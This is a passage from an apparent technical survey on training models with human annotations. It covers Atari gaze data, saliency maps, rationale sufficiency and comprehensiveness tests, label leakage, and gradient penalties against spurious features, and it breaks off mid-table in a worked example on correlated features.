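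Treating an agent's attention as the list of required features would be just as risky. The *Seaquest* agent with γ = 0.9 scored 15% more than the one with 0.99, and in *Ms. Pac-Man* the difference was 18%. Guo and colleagues suggest that the longer horizon draws the *Seaquest* agent's attention to the gauge and away from nearby enemies. Taken at face value, this would mean that the gauge harms the agent's play.

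However, changing γ changes everything the agent learns, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of attending to the gauge. The agents were also poor players. To get *Seaquest* screens that their agents had never reached, Guo and colleagues used human games above 1,800 points, which is a small fraction of the average human score. An agent that hasn't learned to surface in time gains nothing from reading the gauge, so agents this weak can't show what the best achievable score depends on.

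People do look at the oxygen gauge in *Seaquest* when it becomes urgent. Guo and colleagues collected screens from just before an agent lost a life, and in one from this game, both the agent's map and the predicted human map highlight an empty gauge. This attention would show up in a gaze map made only from low-oxygen screens, but not in one averaged over a whole game. Even the low-oxygen map could mislead a learner, because a model that attended to the gauge only once it was empty would get the information too late to reach the surface.

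### Testing what a saliency map suggests

The claim that far-sighted agents use the gauge rests on saliency maps, which have their own problems. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, reviewed how researchers use these maps to explain game-playing agents and found 46 claims in 11 papers, with more direct experimental evidence for only three of the claims. One problem is that blurring a patch produces a screen the game would never show, and the network's response to such a screen may reveal little about its normal behavior.

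Atrey and colleagues tested several explanations by changing the game itself. One was the frequent claim that *Breakout* agents learn to aim the ball at a tunnel through the bricks. Saliency maps do highlight the tunnel, but the highlighting weakened when the team moved the bricks to one side and strengthened when they moved them to the other. One would not expect the tunnel's position to matter in this way if the agent had learned to aim at tunnels in general.

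In an agent's saliency maps for *Amidar*, a game similar to *Pac-Man*, the displayed score was often as salient as the player's character. When Atrey and colleagues changed the display during play, for instance by resetting it to zero every few steps or showing random numbers, the agent earned fewer points, usually because it died earlier. The agent therefore relied on the display, even though the number shown has no effect on the game. A person who left the score unmarked would have been right, and a developer who used the saliency map to correct that person would have added a spurious feature. The map was also a poor guide to how much the agent relied on the score, which stayed about equally salient under all the changes even though some reduced the agent's points much more than others.

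They conclude that saliency maps can suggest hypotheses but can't confirm them, and Guo and colleagues accept this limit. A proper test for the oxygen gauge would lower the oxygen level in the game, leave everything else unchanged, and check whether the agent surfaces earlier.

### Using things without looking at them

Guo and colleagues hold that if a player looks at something, that is enough to show it matters, but that something can matter without being looked at. There is good evidence for the second claim. In *Estimating Central, Peripheral, and Temporal Visual Contributions to Human Decision Making*, Krauss and Yairi (2026) trained networks to predict the *Atari-HEAD* players' next actions in all 20 games, withholding different information from each network. The drops in performance below are relative to a network's margin over always guessing the most common action, and they vary with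 what other information the network has.

| Information withheld | Median drop in prediction |
|---|---|
| Everything more than about 6 degrees from the player's gaze | 35% to 44% |
| Gaze maps | 2% to 3% |
| Earlier screens from the last 2.25 seconds | 2% to 16% |

In *Space Invaders*, for example, a player looked at the aliens while the player's cannon was under a shield at the bottom of the screen. The player moved right to get a clear shot. Networks given only the area around the player's gaze predicted that the player would fire at once, because they had little or no information about the shield.

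The size of the drop needs careful interpretation because a circle with a radius of 6 degrees covers only about 9% of the screen, which measured about 45 by 29 degrees. Withholding the other 91% would hurt most predictions. Krauss and Yairi did not run the reverse test, in which the network would lose the area the player was looking at and keep the rest. They also measured what predicts the player's action, and a good predictor need not be a cause. For example, a brake light on a dashboard predicts braking but does not cause it.

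Experiments that restrict what people can see give more direct evidence. Krauss and Yairi cite one by Nuthmann, who had people search for objects in pictures of real scenes. People searched nearly as well without the centre of their vision, but much worse without the area around it. The result shows that people use information away from the point of gaze, though searching a still picture differs from playing *Seaquest*.

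Memory is harder to measure this way. Withholding earlier screens made little difference when the network was given the whole current screen, but reduced its performance by 16% when it was given only the area around the gaze. Krauss and Yairi think the larger figure is closer to the truth, because much of what a player has to recall is still visible elsewhere on the current screen, where a network given the whole screen can find it.

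### Looking at things without using them

The evidence suggests that looking at something doesn't always mean paying attention to it. Open eyes always point somewhere, so an eye tracker records a location even when the player is distracted. Krauss and Yairi grouped game screens by how well each network predicted the player's action, and about one screen in six fell into a group where all the networks did badly. They suggest that players may have been briefly inattentive or had unsteady hands. Gaze data recorded at such moments looks like any other gaze data.

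People can also look at something without noticing it. *The invisible 800-pound gorilla* describes an experiment by Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013), who asked radiologists and untrained people to search a stack of lung scans for suspicious nodules without telling them that a handful of the slides contained a picture of a gorilla. None of the untrained people noticed it, and only four of the 24 radiologists did. Many of the radiologists who missed the gorilla had looked straight at it. A map of their gaze would mark it as relevant to finding nodules, although it had no bearing on the task.

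The proportion of people who missed the gorilla doesn't carry over to game players. Hults and colleagues use the term inattentional blindness only for failures to notice something unexpected, and *Seaquest* players know the gauge is there. But people also miss things their job requires them to notice. Hults and colleagues describe a study of brain scans from 60 patients with known lesions, in which radiologists doing a routine reading missed lesions in 21 patients. Two radiologists told to look for that kind of lesion found at least one in an average of 55.5 of the 60 patients. What people notice depends on what they are looking for, so anyone who reuses gaze data needs to know what instructions the participants were given.

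### Inferring attention from play alone

If gaze data omit what players hold in memory or see from the corner of the eye, the players' actions might reveal it. Krauss and Yairi (2025) tried this in *Deriving Decision-Relevant Visual Features from Human Gameplay for Reinforcement Learning*. They divided each screen into a 21 by 21 grid and trained a network to choose a limited number of cells to keep. They filled the other cells from a randomly chosen screen and trained a second network to predict the player's action from the combined image. The accuracy of its predictions measured how well the first network had chosen.

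The method found small sets of features in six games. In *Seaquest* and *Freeway*, about 2% of the cells were enough to predict human actions with at least 97% of the best accuracy. When it could keep 16% of the cells, the method beat a mask based on three seconds of predicted gaze by about 4 percentage points. This advantage is partly expected, because only the learned mask was trained to predict actions.

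It's less clear that the maps show what players were attending to. On a scale where a random map scores 1, maps from human play scored 3.75 for overlap with predicted gaze and maps from trained agents scored 3.25, a difference that could be chance (p = 0.065). A map that favoured the middle of the screen scored 2.92, which was not reliably worse than the human maps either. Krauss and Yairi acknowledge that nobody has a true record of internal attention to check the maps against, and that players may never have attended to some of the selected features. For example, a submarine's movement across four consecutive frames can reveal the player's last action, so a network that predicts actions may keep it for the same reason that a cloned driver relies on the brake light. The researchers also switched off interface elements and score displays, which presumably removed the oxygen gauge, so the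 study can't show whether players tracked it.

Training new agents that could see only the selected cells produced more useful evidence about gaze. On a scale where an agent with the full screen scores 1 and random play scores 0, agents limited to the cells inferred from human play averaged 1.10, not reliably different from 1. Agents limited to an equally large area of predicted gaze averaged 0.52 and did badly in all six games. The exact figures are uncertain because there were only three training runs per game, but the gap between the two groups is large (p = 0.0024). A developer who deletes everything people don't look at is likely to delete something the agent needs.

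### Expectations that stop working

Even a complete record of a player's attention would partly reflect what the player expected to matter. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) tested how much people depend on such expectations. They built a game in which a character climbs ladders, avoids enemies and spikes, and takes a key to a door, then changed its appearance without changing how it worked. They recruited 120 new players for each version and told them nothing about the goal.

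| Version | Average time to finish (minutes) | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Plain blocks instead of recognisable objects | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Misleading pictures, such as coins for enemies and fire for ladders | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Extra blocks that hide where the objects are | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All visual clues hidden | 20 | 40 |

Nearly everyone picked up the key before going to the door in the original game, but only 42 of 120 did in the version with plain blocks. To check whether the altered versions were just harder to see, Dubey and colleagues trained a learning agent on similar versions of a smaller game. Most changes made no significant difference to the agent, but it needed nearly twice as many steps when things that behaved alike no longer looked alike.

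Misleading pictures produce both kinds of annotation error. A person who expects coins to be good and fire to be dangerous would mark the coins as something to collect and might never consider the fire as a way up. Another of their games, with a robot, a princess and rewards hidden in what looked like empty space, shows an omission directly. All 30 players assumed that the princess was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. An agent that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

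Nobody tracked the players' eyes in these experiments, but gaze data would very likely have missed the empty space too, since players had no reason to look at it. Players' expectations help when they fit the game. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, for example, the gaze model in Guo and colleagues' study highlighted a new enemy that the agents ignored. Expectations fail when the training game and the game in use look the same but work differently, or look different but work the same. Developers should retest an annotation from players who know one version before applying it to another.

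### What to log and what to test

The *Atari-HEAD* files contain much of the data a careful analysis needs. For each frame, they record the gaze positions, the action, the reward and the player's decision time. For each trial, they record the tracking error and the share of frames with fewer than ten gaze samples, usually because the player blinked. Frames without enough samples should count as missing data, because otherwise the analysis would treat a blink as evidence that everything on the screen was irrelevant.

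Logging the game's internal state, such as the exact oxygen level, and the instructions players received also helps. A developer can then make separate gaze maps for high and low oxygen, or for the seconds before a life is lost. Total looking time is a poor measure of what matters. A player who glances at the oxygen gauge for 200 milliseconds every ten seconds spends only 2% of the time on it, so a 5% threshold would exclude the gauge. Counting how often the player returns to each object would reveal these regular checks.

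To find out how players keep track of something they seldom look at, the researcher has to change it. Changing the gauge in two ways would show which of the likely methods a player uses, at least if the player relies on only one.

| How the player tracks oxygen | If the gauge is hidden | If the gauge drops to nearly empty while the player looks elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| By looking at the gauge | Surfaces at the wrong time | Surfaces early, but only after the next look |
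| By peripheral vision | Surfaces at the wrong time | Surfaces early without looking |
| By memory or counting | Surfaces at about the right time | Surfaces at the usual time |

If the researcher changed only the display and left the real oxygen supply alone, players would not learn of the change from how the game plays. The researcher should use each trick sparingly, because players who learn that the gauge is unreliable will start to watch it or ignore it.

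These tests explain the player's behaviour, but a learner may need the gauge even if the player doesn't. The developer should therefore list everything the players seldom looked at, including displays at the edge of the screen, and train agents with and without each group of these features. The agents have to be good enough to use the features, and the games have to run long enough for them to matter.

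## Testing highlighted words and image regions

A highlight is easier to test than a gaze map. A developer can delete everything outside the highlight and check whether a trained model still gives the same answer, then delete only the highlight and check again. Neither test needs new annotation, so both are worth running before training on the highlights. But useful highlights can do badly on these tests, and highlights can get perfect results when the model is only relying on patterns in how people chose them.

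### Keeping the highlight, then removing it

*ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) turned the two tests into scores. It combines seven datasets in which people highlighted the evidence for each text's label. Let m(x) be the probability a model gives its predicted label given the full text x, and let r be the highlighted words.

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r)

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

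A low sufficiency score is good, which can be confusing, because it means the model loses little confidence when it is given only the highlight. A high comprehensiveness score is also good, because it means removing the highlight took away much of the support for the answer.

Suppose a model gives "A warm, funny and beautifully acted film" a 0.95 probability of being a positive review. The numbers are invented.

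| Highlight | Probability from the highlight alone | Probability without the highlight | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| funny | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| warm, funny, beautifully | 0.94 | 0.55 | 0.01 | 0.40 |
| film | 0.55 | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.00 |

The word "funny" is sufficient but not comprehensive, because "warm" and "beautifully" still lead to the same answer when it is removed. The submarine game with two oxygen gauges had the same structure. An annotator who only has to justify the label can reasonably stop at "funny". DeYoung and colleagues could not assume that the original annotators of some datasets had marked all the evidence, so they collected fuller highlights for part of the test data. Before treating unmarked words as irrelevant, a developer should find out whether the annotators had to mark all the evidence or only enough to justify the label.

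The scores also need to be compared with scores for randomly chosen words. In e-SNLI, one of the ERASER datasets, the task is to decide whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it or does neither. The words that a model's attention weights ranked highest in this dataset had an average sufficiency score of 0.583. Random words did better, with a score of 0.487 (lower is better).

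### How human highlights score

Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, applied both tests to human highlights from six datasets, using four kinds of model. They subtracted the sufficiency score from 1, so that higher is better for both measures, and limited both scores to between 0 and 1. The highlights often scored poorly. With RoBERTa, the most accurate of the models, comprehensiveness was only 0.3 to 0.5. In five of the six datasets, sufficiency was lower with RoBERTa than with logistic regression or a random forest, two much simpler models.

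Some of the low scores came from omissions. One annotator, checking a claim that the album *No Way Out* was released in 1997, omitted the album's title from the highlight, which scored 0.005 for sufficiency. Other highlights were adequate but scored low because of flaws in the model. One text described a man sitting on a couch, and the next sentence said he was lying down. The highlight contained the contradiction but scored 0.002 because the model had not learned that sitting and lying down conflict.

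A model's default answer can distort the scores too. In a dataset of comments by Wikipedia editors, annotators highlighted personal attacks, so a harmless comment had no highlight at all. The model predicted "no attack" for an empty text, and one such empty highlight scored 0.971 for sufficiency. Carton and colleagues correct for this by rescaling the score against an empty input:

normalised sufficiency = (S(r) − S(nothing)) / (1 − S(nothing))

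Here S(r) is the sufficiency of the highlight and S(nothing) is the sufficiency of an empty highlight. The two are equal for the harmless comment, so its score drops to zero.

Both measures also use the model's own prediction, whether or not it is right. If a model answers wrongly from the full text and the highlight corrects it, the probability of the original answer falls and sufficiency gets worse. This may be why highlights in MultiRC, a reading-comprehension dataset, scored only 0.85 even though RoBERTa was more accurate with the highlights alone. A developer who wants to know whether highlights help with a task therefore needs to measure accuracy as well. In four of the six datasets, RoBERTa was more accurate with highlights alone than with full texts, though in some cases only after training on the highlights.

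### Separating irrelevant words from redundant ones

Neither score detects padding, since a highlight that covers the whole text is perfectly sufficient and as comprehensive as possible. To detect it, Carton and colleagues draw "fidelity curves". They remove a random 5% of the words from a highlight, then 10%, and so on up to 100%, and recompute both scores each time. The removed words rejoin the rest of the text, which the comprehensiveness test uses.

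| What the highlight contains | Sufficiency as words leave | Comprehensiveness as words leave |
|---|---|---|
| A few words, each informative | Falls fast | Falls fast |
| Several words that each give the answer | Falls slowly | Falls fast |
| Many irrelevant words | Falls slowly | Falls slowly |
| Words that give the answer only together | Falls fast | Falls slowly |

Removing "warm" from the highlight in the film review barely changes sufficiency, because "funny" still gives the answer. But it lowers comprehensiveness, because "warm" is now in the rest of the text, where the model can use it to recover the answer. Removing "film" instead changes neither score much.

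Highlights in the two film-review datasets and the personal-attack dataset were redundant. In MultiRC and e-SNLI, which require the model to relate one text to another, the highlighted words mostly depended on each other. In FEVER, which requires checking a claim against a Wikipedia passage, both scores fell quickly. The paper attributes this to irrelevant words, but according to its own table, this pattern indicates a concise highlight. Six datasets with different instructions to annotators are too few to show that the type of task causes these differences, but they suggest that omitting a word does less harm in a film review, where another word can provide the same evidence, than in a question that needs several facts at once.

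### Why cut-down text can understate a highlight's value

Deleting most of a text leaves fragments unlike anything in the training data. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) give an extreme example in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. Suppose someone trains a model to classify single words as positive or negative, then tests it by replacing the word with a blank placeholder. The placeholder never appeared in training, so the model's output depends largely on its design and random starting weights. A low score for a highlight may likewise mean only that the model handles fragments badly.

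Accuracy also depends on how the unhighlighted words are removed. Carton, Kanoria and Tan (2021), in *What to Learn, and How*, tested highlights from MultiRC, FEVER and e-SNLI on BERT, an older language model from the same family as RoBERTa. Replacing the unhighlighted words with placeholders gave lower accuracy on all three datasets than deleting them.

To fix this, Hase and colleagues add a shortened copy of every training example, which keeps a random 5% to 50% of the words and has the same label. Accuracy on ordinary text fell by an average of only 0.7 percentage points across six datasets. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) similarly proposes models that can handle masked words. Researchers still use such tests, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) adds the useful precaution of keeping the number of words equal when comparing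 different kinds of explanation.

### Why highlights can give away the answer

A developer could instead train the model on the human highlights to make it familiar with fragments. This risks the opposite error, because which words are highlighted can reveal the label. In *e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018), the annotators knew the right label before they started, and the highlighting rules depended on it. If the second sentence followed from the first, they had to mark at least one word in the first. If the sentences conflicted, they had to mark at least one word in each. If neither was true, they could mark words only in the second sentence. A model trained on these highlights can learn that an unmarked first sentence means "neither", without learning how the sentences relate.

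This problem is called label leakage. Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024), in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage*, define its absence as follows:

P(label | shown values) = P(label | shown values, and the selector chose to show them)

The choice of what to show must give no information about the label beyond the values shown. In one example of a violation, the label is the sum of two independent features, each 0 or 1.

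| First feature | Second feature | What the selector shows | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | First feature is 1 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | Second feature is 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | Second feature is 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | Nothing | 0 |

When the second feature is 1, labels 1 and 2 should be equally likely. But this selector shows a second feature of 1 only when the label is 1. A model can therefore predict every label correctly with five of the eight values hidden, even though the task requires both features.

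Oosterhuis and colleagues prove that a selection conveys no information beyond the selected values only if its probability depends on those values alone. Human annotators normally can't guarantee this, because they read everything before they choose. An annotator who knows that a mixed review counts as positive may highlight "superb acting" and leave out "dreadful plot". A model that receives only the highlight will be too confident that the review is positive. *Don't be fooled* (2023) proves that automatic explanations can have the same effect when the method that chooses them uses the predicted label. Training on random cuts, as Hase and colleagues do, keeps a model from learning the annotators' formatting rules, but it doesn't correct one-sided highlights.

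Leakage can also hide omissions. *Hide&Seek* (2026) studies "switch features", which determine which other features matter. In an invented example, a contract has one refund clause for companies and another for private buyers. An annotator who highlights only the clause for private buyers has omitted a required feature, the type of buyer. A model given only the highlighted text will still answer correctly, because the annotator has already selected the relevant clause. In use, the model will receive both clauses without a highlight, so it will need the type of buyer to choose between them.

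Carton and colleagues' results on e-SNLI show that the two distortions can produce very different estimates. BERT was right 89.7% of the time with the full text. With highlights alone, it scored 73.9% if it had trained only on full texts and nearly 100% if it had also trained on the highlights. Carton and colleagues suggest that the true value lies between these two scores. That range includes the full-text score, so it is unclear whether the highlights help at all. On MultiRC, accuracy was higher with highlights alone than with the full text under both kinds of training.

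### Dropping words and adding words

In one MultiRC story, Susan has five friends and calls all of them about her birthday party. One model selected which words to base its answer on, and it wrongly rejected "5" as the number of people she called, apparently because its selection left out how many friends she has. The same model accepted "5" when it received only the words that people had highlighted. Across the dataset, BERT's accuracy rose from 68% with the full text to 74% with the human highlights alone, without any training on highlights.

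Carton and colleagues then removed random words from the highlights. The advantage over the full text disappeared once about 40% of the highlighted words were gone. Adding random words from the rest of the text reduced accuracy much less, even when it doubled the number of highlighted words.

Part of this difference is built into the comparison. Restoring every word gives the full text, which scores 68%, so it loses only the 6 points the highlights had gained, while removing every word leaves an empty text. Dropping random words also breaks up sentences, but the model's unfamiliarity with broken text can't explain the whole result, because the pattern remained after the model had trained on highlights.

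The highlights improved accuracy on average, but they also caused some errors. On 26% of the MultiRC questions, the model answered wrongly when it received only the highlight. With the full text, it answered 27% of these same questions correctly. This implies that out of every 100 MultiRC questions, the highlights spoiled about 7 correct answers and fixed about 13 wrong ones.

On FEVER, accuracy fell below the full-text level almost as soon as the researchers dropped or added words. Among only the highlights that had worked before these changes, adding words did little harm, but dropping about 10% of the words erased the advantage over the full text. On e-SNLI, the result depended on how the model was trained. Dropping words hurt the ordinary model, and adding them helped it slightly. For the model also trained on highlights, adding words hurt more than dropping them. Leakage may explain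 this reversal, because one added word in the first sentence hides the fact that the annotator marked nothing there.

### From a good test to a better model

Once a model is in use, nobody supplies highlights, so a system that relies on them has to learn to produce them. Carton and colleagues started from a common design in which one network learns to select the words a person would highlight and a second network answers from the selection. On MultiRC, this system scored 67.0%, slightly worse than ordinary BERT. They then tried four changes and estimated the effect of each on accuracy, in percentage points, using regression across all the resulting models. A dagger marks estimates that were not statistically significant.

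| Change | MultiRC | FEVER | e-SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalise missed words more than extra ones | +1.7 | +0.7 | +0.5† |
| Select whole sentences | +1.5 | +0.1† | Not tried |
| Tag words as important or unimportant instead of hiding any | +1.2 | +0.6 | −1.0 |
| Learn only from highlights that led to a right answer | +0.4† | −0.6 | −3.2 |

The best combination raised accuracy over ordinary BERT from 68.1% to 71.2% on MultiRC and from 90.2% to 91.5% on FEVER. The rise on e-SNLI, from 89.7% to 90.1%, could be chance. These gains are probably somewhat overstated, since each came from the best of 72 versions, or 36 for e-SNLI, but the regression supports the same changes on MultiRC. The best MultiRC version selected 78% of the words people had highlighted, compared with 53% for the original design. More than half of the words it selected were not highlighted by people.

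Discarding the highlights that failed the test was the least successful change. It made the system worse at finding even the good highlights, perhaps because it left fewer examples to learn from. The test was more useful for judging whole datasets, since its results had suggested a large benefit on MultiRC, a small one on FEVER and an unclear one on e-SNLI. Three datasets are too few to show that the test predicts the benefit of training, and a larger comparison found no dependable link between test results and that benefit.

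*Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2025) compared sufficiency with training gains on six datasets and four language models of 110 to 160 million parameters. Its matching constraint penalised any difference between a model's attention and the human highlights. This improved the average result in 6 to 8 of 14 task versions, depending on the model. The largest gain for BERT was 14%, on recognising arguments about topics that were not in its training data.

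Across the six datasets, highlights with better sufficiency scores tended to help BERT more, but the correlation of −0.49 could easily be chance (p = 0.33). For the other models, the relationship was weak or absent. With only six datasets, a correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant, so a moderate link is still possible. The results do show that a good sufficiency score doesn't guarantee that training on the highlights will help.

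Kamp and colleagues also looked at individual texts and found that, for some models, predictions were more often correct where the words outside the highlight contributed most. They conclude that sufficiency measures the effect of the context more than the quality of the highlight. However, some of this pattern follows from how their score is calculated, which is the probability of the right label given the full text minus its probability given the highlight. With two possible labels, the score can exceed 0.5 only if the model was right about the full text, and it can fall below −0.5 only if the model was wrong.

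They also compared two versions of the highlights for hateful posts. The wide version included every word that any annotator had marked, and the strict version included only words that all of them had marked. The wide version mostly gave larger relative gains, such as 22% compared with 14% for a model called ModernBERT, so they recommend collecting several people's views. But the baseline models, which used the same posts and labels and no highlights, happened to score differently in the two comparisons (0.499 and 0.547 for ModernBERT, where 1 is perfect). ModernBERT scored about 0.61 after training with the wide version and 0.62 with the strict one, so the larger gain seems to come from a weaker baseline.

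### Testing image regions on people

For images, Das and colleagues tested the marked regions on people instead of a model. Their dataset, VQA-HAT, contains maps for about 60,000 pairs of photographs and questions, which they intended for checking where models attend and for training models. Online workers sharpened parts of a blurred photograph by rubbing them with the mouse. Other people then tried to answer the question from the partly sharpened picture. The researchers compared three ways of collecting the maps.

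| What the annotator saw | Accuracy of the people who answered later |
|---|---|
| Blurred picture | 75.2% |
| Blurred picture and the right answer | 78.7% |
| Blurred picture, original picture and the right answer | 71.2% |
| No annotation; the later group saw the original | 80.0% |

Annotators who didn't know the answer sometimes stopped too early and missed part of what mattered. Those who could see the original found it hard to imagine what someone without it would need. Giving annotators the answer but not the original worked best, though their choices of region may have leaked some information about the answer. For example, if the question is whether there is a dog in the picture, a single sharpened patch suggests that there is. Oosterhuis and colleagues propose a leak-free procedure that reveals features in steps and bases each choice only on what is already visible. Working from the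 blurred picture alone comes closer to this procedure, but annotators who work this way will omit more.

The 78.7% is close to the 80.0%, but the unmarked regions were still visible as a blur. A developer who blacks them out will remove more than this test did. Das and colleagues also don't report accuracy for people who saw only the fully blurred picture, who could probably answer some questions from the blur or from common sense. Without that figure, it's hard to tell how much the sharpened regions contributed.

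Showing that a region is necessary is harder than showing that it is sufficient. If the region containing a cat is enough to answer "What animal is present in the picture?", so is every larger region that includes it. A necessary map would have to be the smallest region that is still enough, but blacking out different pixels of the cat could leave different small regions that are each enough to answer the question. Das and colleagues therefore call the necessary pixel map ill-posed, and ask what more meaningful unit could replace the pixel. A practical choice is to remove whole objects, or parts such as the cat's head.

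Words are meaningful units, so annotators can check them one at a time. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *An Interpretability Evaluation Benchmark for Pre-trained Language Models*, required that a person could answer correctly from the highlighted words, and that removing any of those words would change the answer or make it hard to find. Human judges don't have a model's trouble with fragments, but they use knowledge that a model may lack. One question in the benchmark is which country lies directly east of Belgium, and no highlight will help a model that hasn't learned where Germany is.

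### Which error to risk

For tasks like MultiRC and FEVER, the results favour generous marking. Annotators should include a word when in doubt and mark whole sentences when the evidence spans several words. Training on their marks should penalise a system more for missing a marked word than for selecting an extra one. The e-SNLI results are an exception for models trained directly on highlights.

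Carton and colleagues tested only tasks that compare a text with a question or claim. They expect highlights for sentiment tasks to contain more redundancy, which would make omissions less harmful. They did not test images, gaze or game-playing agents. Leaving an oxygen gauge out of the highlighted regions could do more harm than leaving out a word, because nothing else on the screen shows the oxygen level.

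Their experiments also provide little evidence about spurious features. The added words were random, so they formed no consistent pattern for the model to learn, and the test texts came from the same source as the training texts. A developer can test whether a marked feature is spurious by removing and adding whole features instead of random words, and measuring accuracy on data from the setting where the model will be used.

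## Penalising a model for using features people call irrelevant

The simplest way to stop a model from using a spurious feature is to delete the feature, as in the driving example, where one policy's input excluded the dashboard. Deletion is awkward when the feature appears in a different place in each image, and risky when the person who called it irrelevant might be wrong. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) instead leaves the feature in the input and penalises the model for responding to it. Many later exclusion constraints are variations on this penalty.

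Their motivating example is a model for deciding which pneumonia patients needed care first, which Caruana and colleagues described in 2015. The model learned that asthma made readmission to hospital less likely. Pneumonia is more dangerous for people with asthma, but hospitals had given those patients better care, and the training data reflected the results of that care. If a hospital had used the model to give asthma patients lower priority, it would have taken away the care that made the prediction true.

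### How the penalty works

The annotation is a mask, A, with one entry for each feature of each training example. An entry of 1 means that the feature should be irrelevant in that example, and 0 means no restriction. The loss, which training tries to make as small as possible, has three terms:

loss = Σ −log p(right class) + λ₁ Σ (A × g)² + λ₂ Σ θ²

The first sum runs over the training examples and is the usual penalty for wrong answers. The second runs over every feature of every example and penalises the use of masked features. The third runs over the model's weights, θ, and keeps them small, which makes the model's output change more smoothly. The settings λ₁ and λ₂ control how much the second and third terms count.

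The input gradient g measures how fast the model's log probabilities, summed over all classes, change as the feature changes. If a two-class model gives one class a probability of 0.95, and brightening a masked pixel by one unit would raise the log-odds of that class by 2, then g is (1 − 2 × 0.95) × 2 = −1.8, and the pixel adds 3.24 × λ₁ to the loss. If the probability were 0.5, the same pixel would add nothing, because the changes in the two log probabilities would cancel. Ross and colleagues chose the sum because it gave slightly more stable results than the log probability of the predicted class alone.

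They also considered rewarding large gradients on relevant features, but decided against it. A model that is rightly confident may respond very little to small changes in a relevant feature, and nobody knows in advance how large the gradient should be. This problem also affects losses that reward attention to marked regions. They preferred a penalty to a ban because human masks may be imprecise.

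Choosing λ₁ is difficult. Developers usually try several values and keep the one with the best accuracy on held-out data, but if those data contain the same spurious feature, this procedure favours values that let the model use it. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ₁ until the first two terms are about equal. They found that a value ten times too large or too small made little difference to accuracy, but a much larger one made the first term negligible, and the model's predictions were no better than guesses. In most of their experiments λ₁ was 1,000.

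### Colours, digits and newsgroup posts

One experiment used images of 5 by 5 pixels in four colours. In the first class, the four corners all had the same colour and the three middle pixels of the top row all had different colours. In the second class, neither condition was true. A model could therefore classify every image correctly by checking either condition, so the labels gave no reason to prefer one over the other.

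A small network trained without a penalty learned the corner rule every time, but it learned the top-row rule when it was penalised for using the corners. The switch took about 1,000 annotated images, or 5% of the data, though 50 were enough when every training batch included some of them. With weaker penalties or fewer annotations, the network used a mixture of the two rules.

Neither set of pixels is required while the other is available, as with the two oxygen gauges in *Seaquest*, but forbidding one can still make learning harder. When data were scarce, masking the corners lowered accuracy, perhaps because four corners can match in only four ways, while three pixels can all differ in 24 ways. When everything except the corners was masked, the network reached 95% accuracy with fewer than 100 examples, compared with nearly 10,000 without a mask.

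Ross and colleagues used handwritten digits to test whether a mask helps when conditions change. Their network was right 96% of the time on ordinary digits. They then added a grey patch to a random corner of each image. In the training images, the patch's brightness was 255 − 25 × the digit, so every 3 had a patch of brightness 180. In the test images, the brightness was random. The network's accuracy was 99.6% on the training images and 55% on the test images. When they used a mask to penalise the network for relying on the patches during training, test accuracy returned to the level for ordinary digits.

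They got a similar result after combining measurements of iris flowers with measurements of breast tumours, so that the model could use either set to choose the class. Without a mask, accuracy fell from 92% to 81% when they removed the flower measurements from the test data. When they masked the flower measurements in training, removing them from the test data made almost no difference. In both experiments the researchers had added the misleading feature themselves, so they knew the mask was right.

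The third dataset consisted of newsgroup posts about atheism or Christianity, which a network classified with 94% accuracy. Ross and colleagues used these posts to check that input gradients pick out the same words as LIME, a slower method that deletes words at random and measures how the prediction changes. They did not test a human mask on this dataset. The two methods largely agreed. Some of the words they picked out were sensible, such as "church" for Christianity, but others, such as "13" for Christianity and "edu" for atheism, were not.

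### Finding different classifiers without a mask

Few people could list in advance every word that is good evidence of a post about Christianity, but most would reject "13" on sight. For this situation, Ross and colleagues propose a procedure that needs no annotation at the start:

1. Train a model with no mask.
2. Mark the features with the largest gradients. They often used a cutoff of 67% of the largest gradient, which typically marked 2% to 5% of the gradient components.
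3. Train another model with a penalty on the marked features.
4. Add that model's largest gradients to the mask and repeat, until accuracy falls or the explanations stop changing.

The result is a set of models that are about equally accurate for different reasons, and a person who knows the subject picks the one that is accurate for the best reasons. That person can also focus on the examples where the models' predictions differ. De Haan and colleagues used the same idea when they chose to query an expert about situations where the policy's action depended on the mask.

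On the colour images, the first model used the corners, the second used the top row, and the third did no better than guessing. On the digits, one repetition restored the accuracy on ordinary digits, although some later models started using the patches again. On the combined flower and tumour data, later models did worse in training but better in the test, so a developer who chose by training accuracy would have picked a model that did worse in the test.

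The procedure cannot distinguish good features from bad ones. It penalises whatever the last model relied on, and if that was a required feature, the next model must make its predictions without it. On the newsgroup posts, training accuracy mostly stayed high while test accuracy was unstable. A person therefore has to judge the results at the end, which is harder when the features are single pixels than when they are words.

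### What a wrong mask does

A model that is forbidden to use a required feature can put extra weight on a correlated one. Suppose the right answer is y = x₁ + x₂, where both features have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9 in the training data. An unconstrained linear model learns a weight of 1 for each and makes no errors. If the model can't use x₂, the best weight on x₁ is 1 + 0.9 = 1.9, because x₂ rises by 0.9 on average for each unit increase in x₁.

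The average squared error in training is 1 − 0.9² = 0.19, while y has a variance of 3.8, so the model explains 95% of the variation. Its gradient for x₂ is zero, as the annotator wanted. Its error in use depends on whether the correlation lasts.

| Correlation in use | Variance of y | Error with x₂ forbidden | Error if the weight on x₁ had stayed at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 3.8 | 0.19 | 1.00 |
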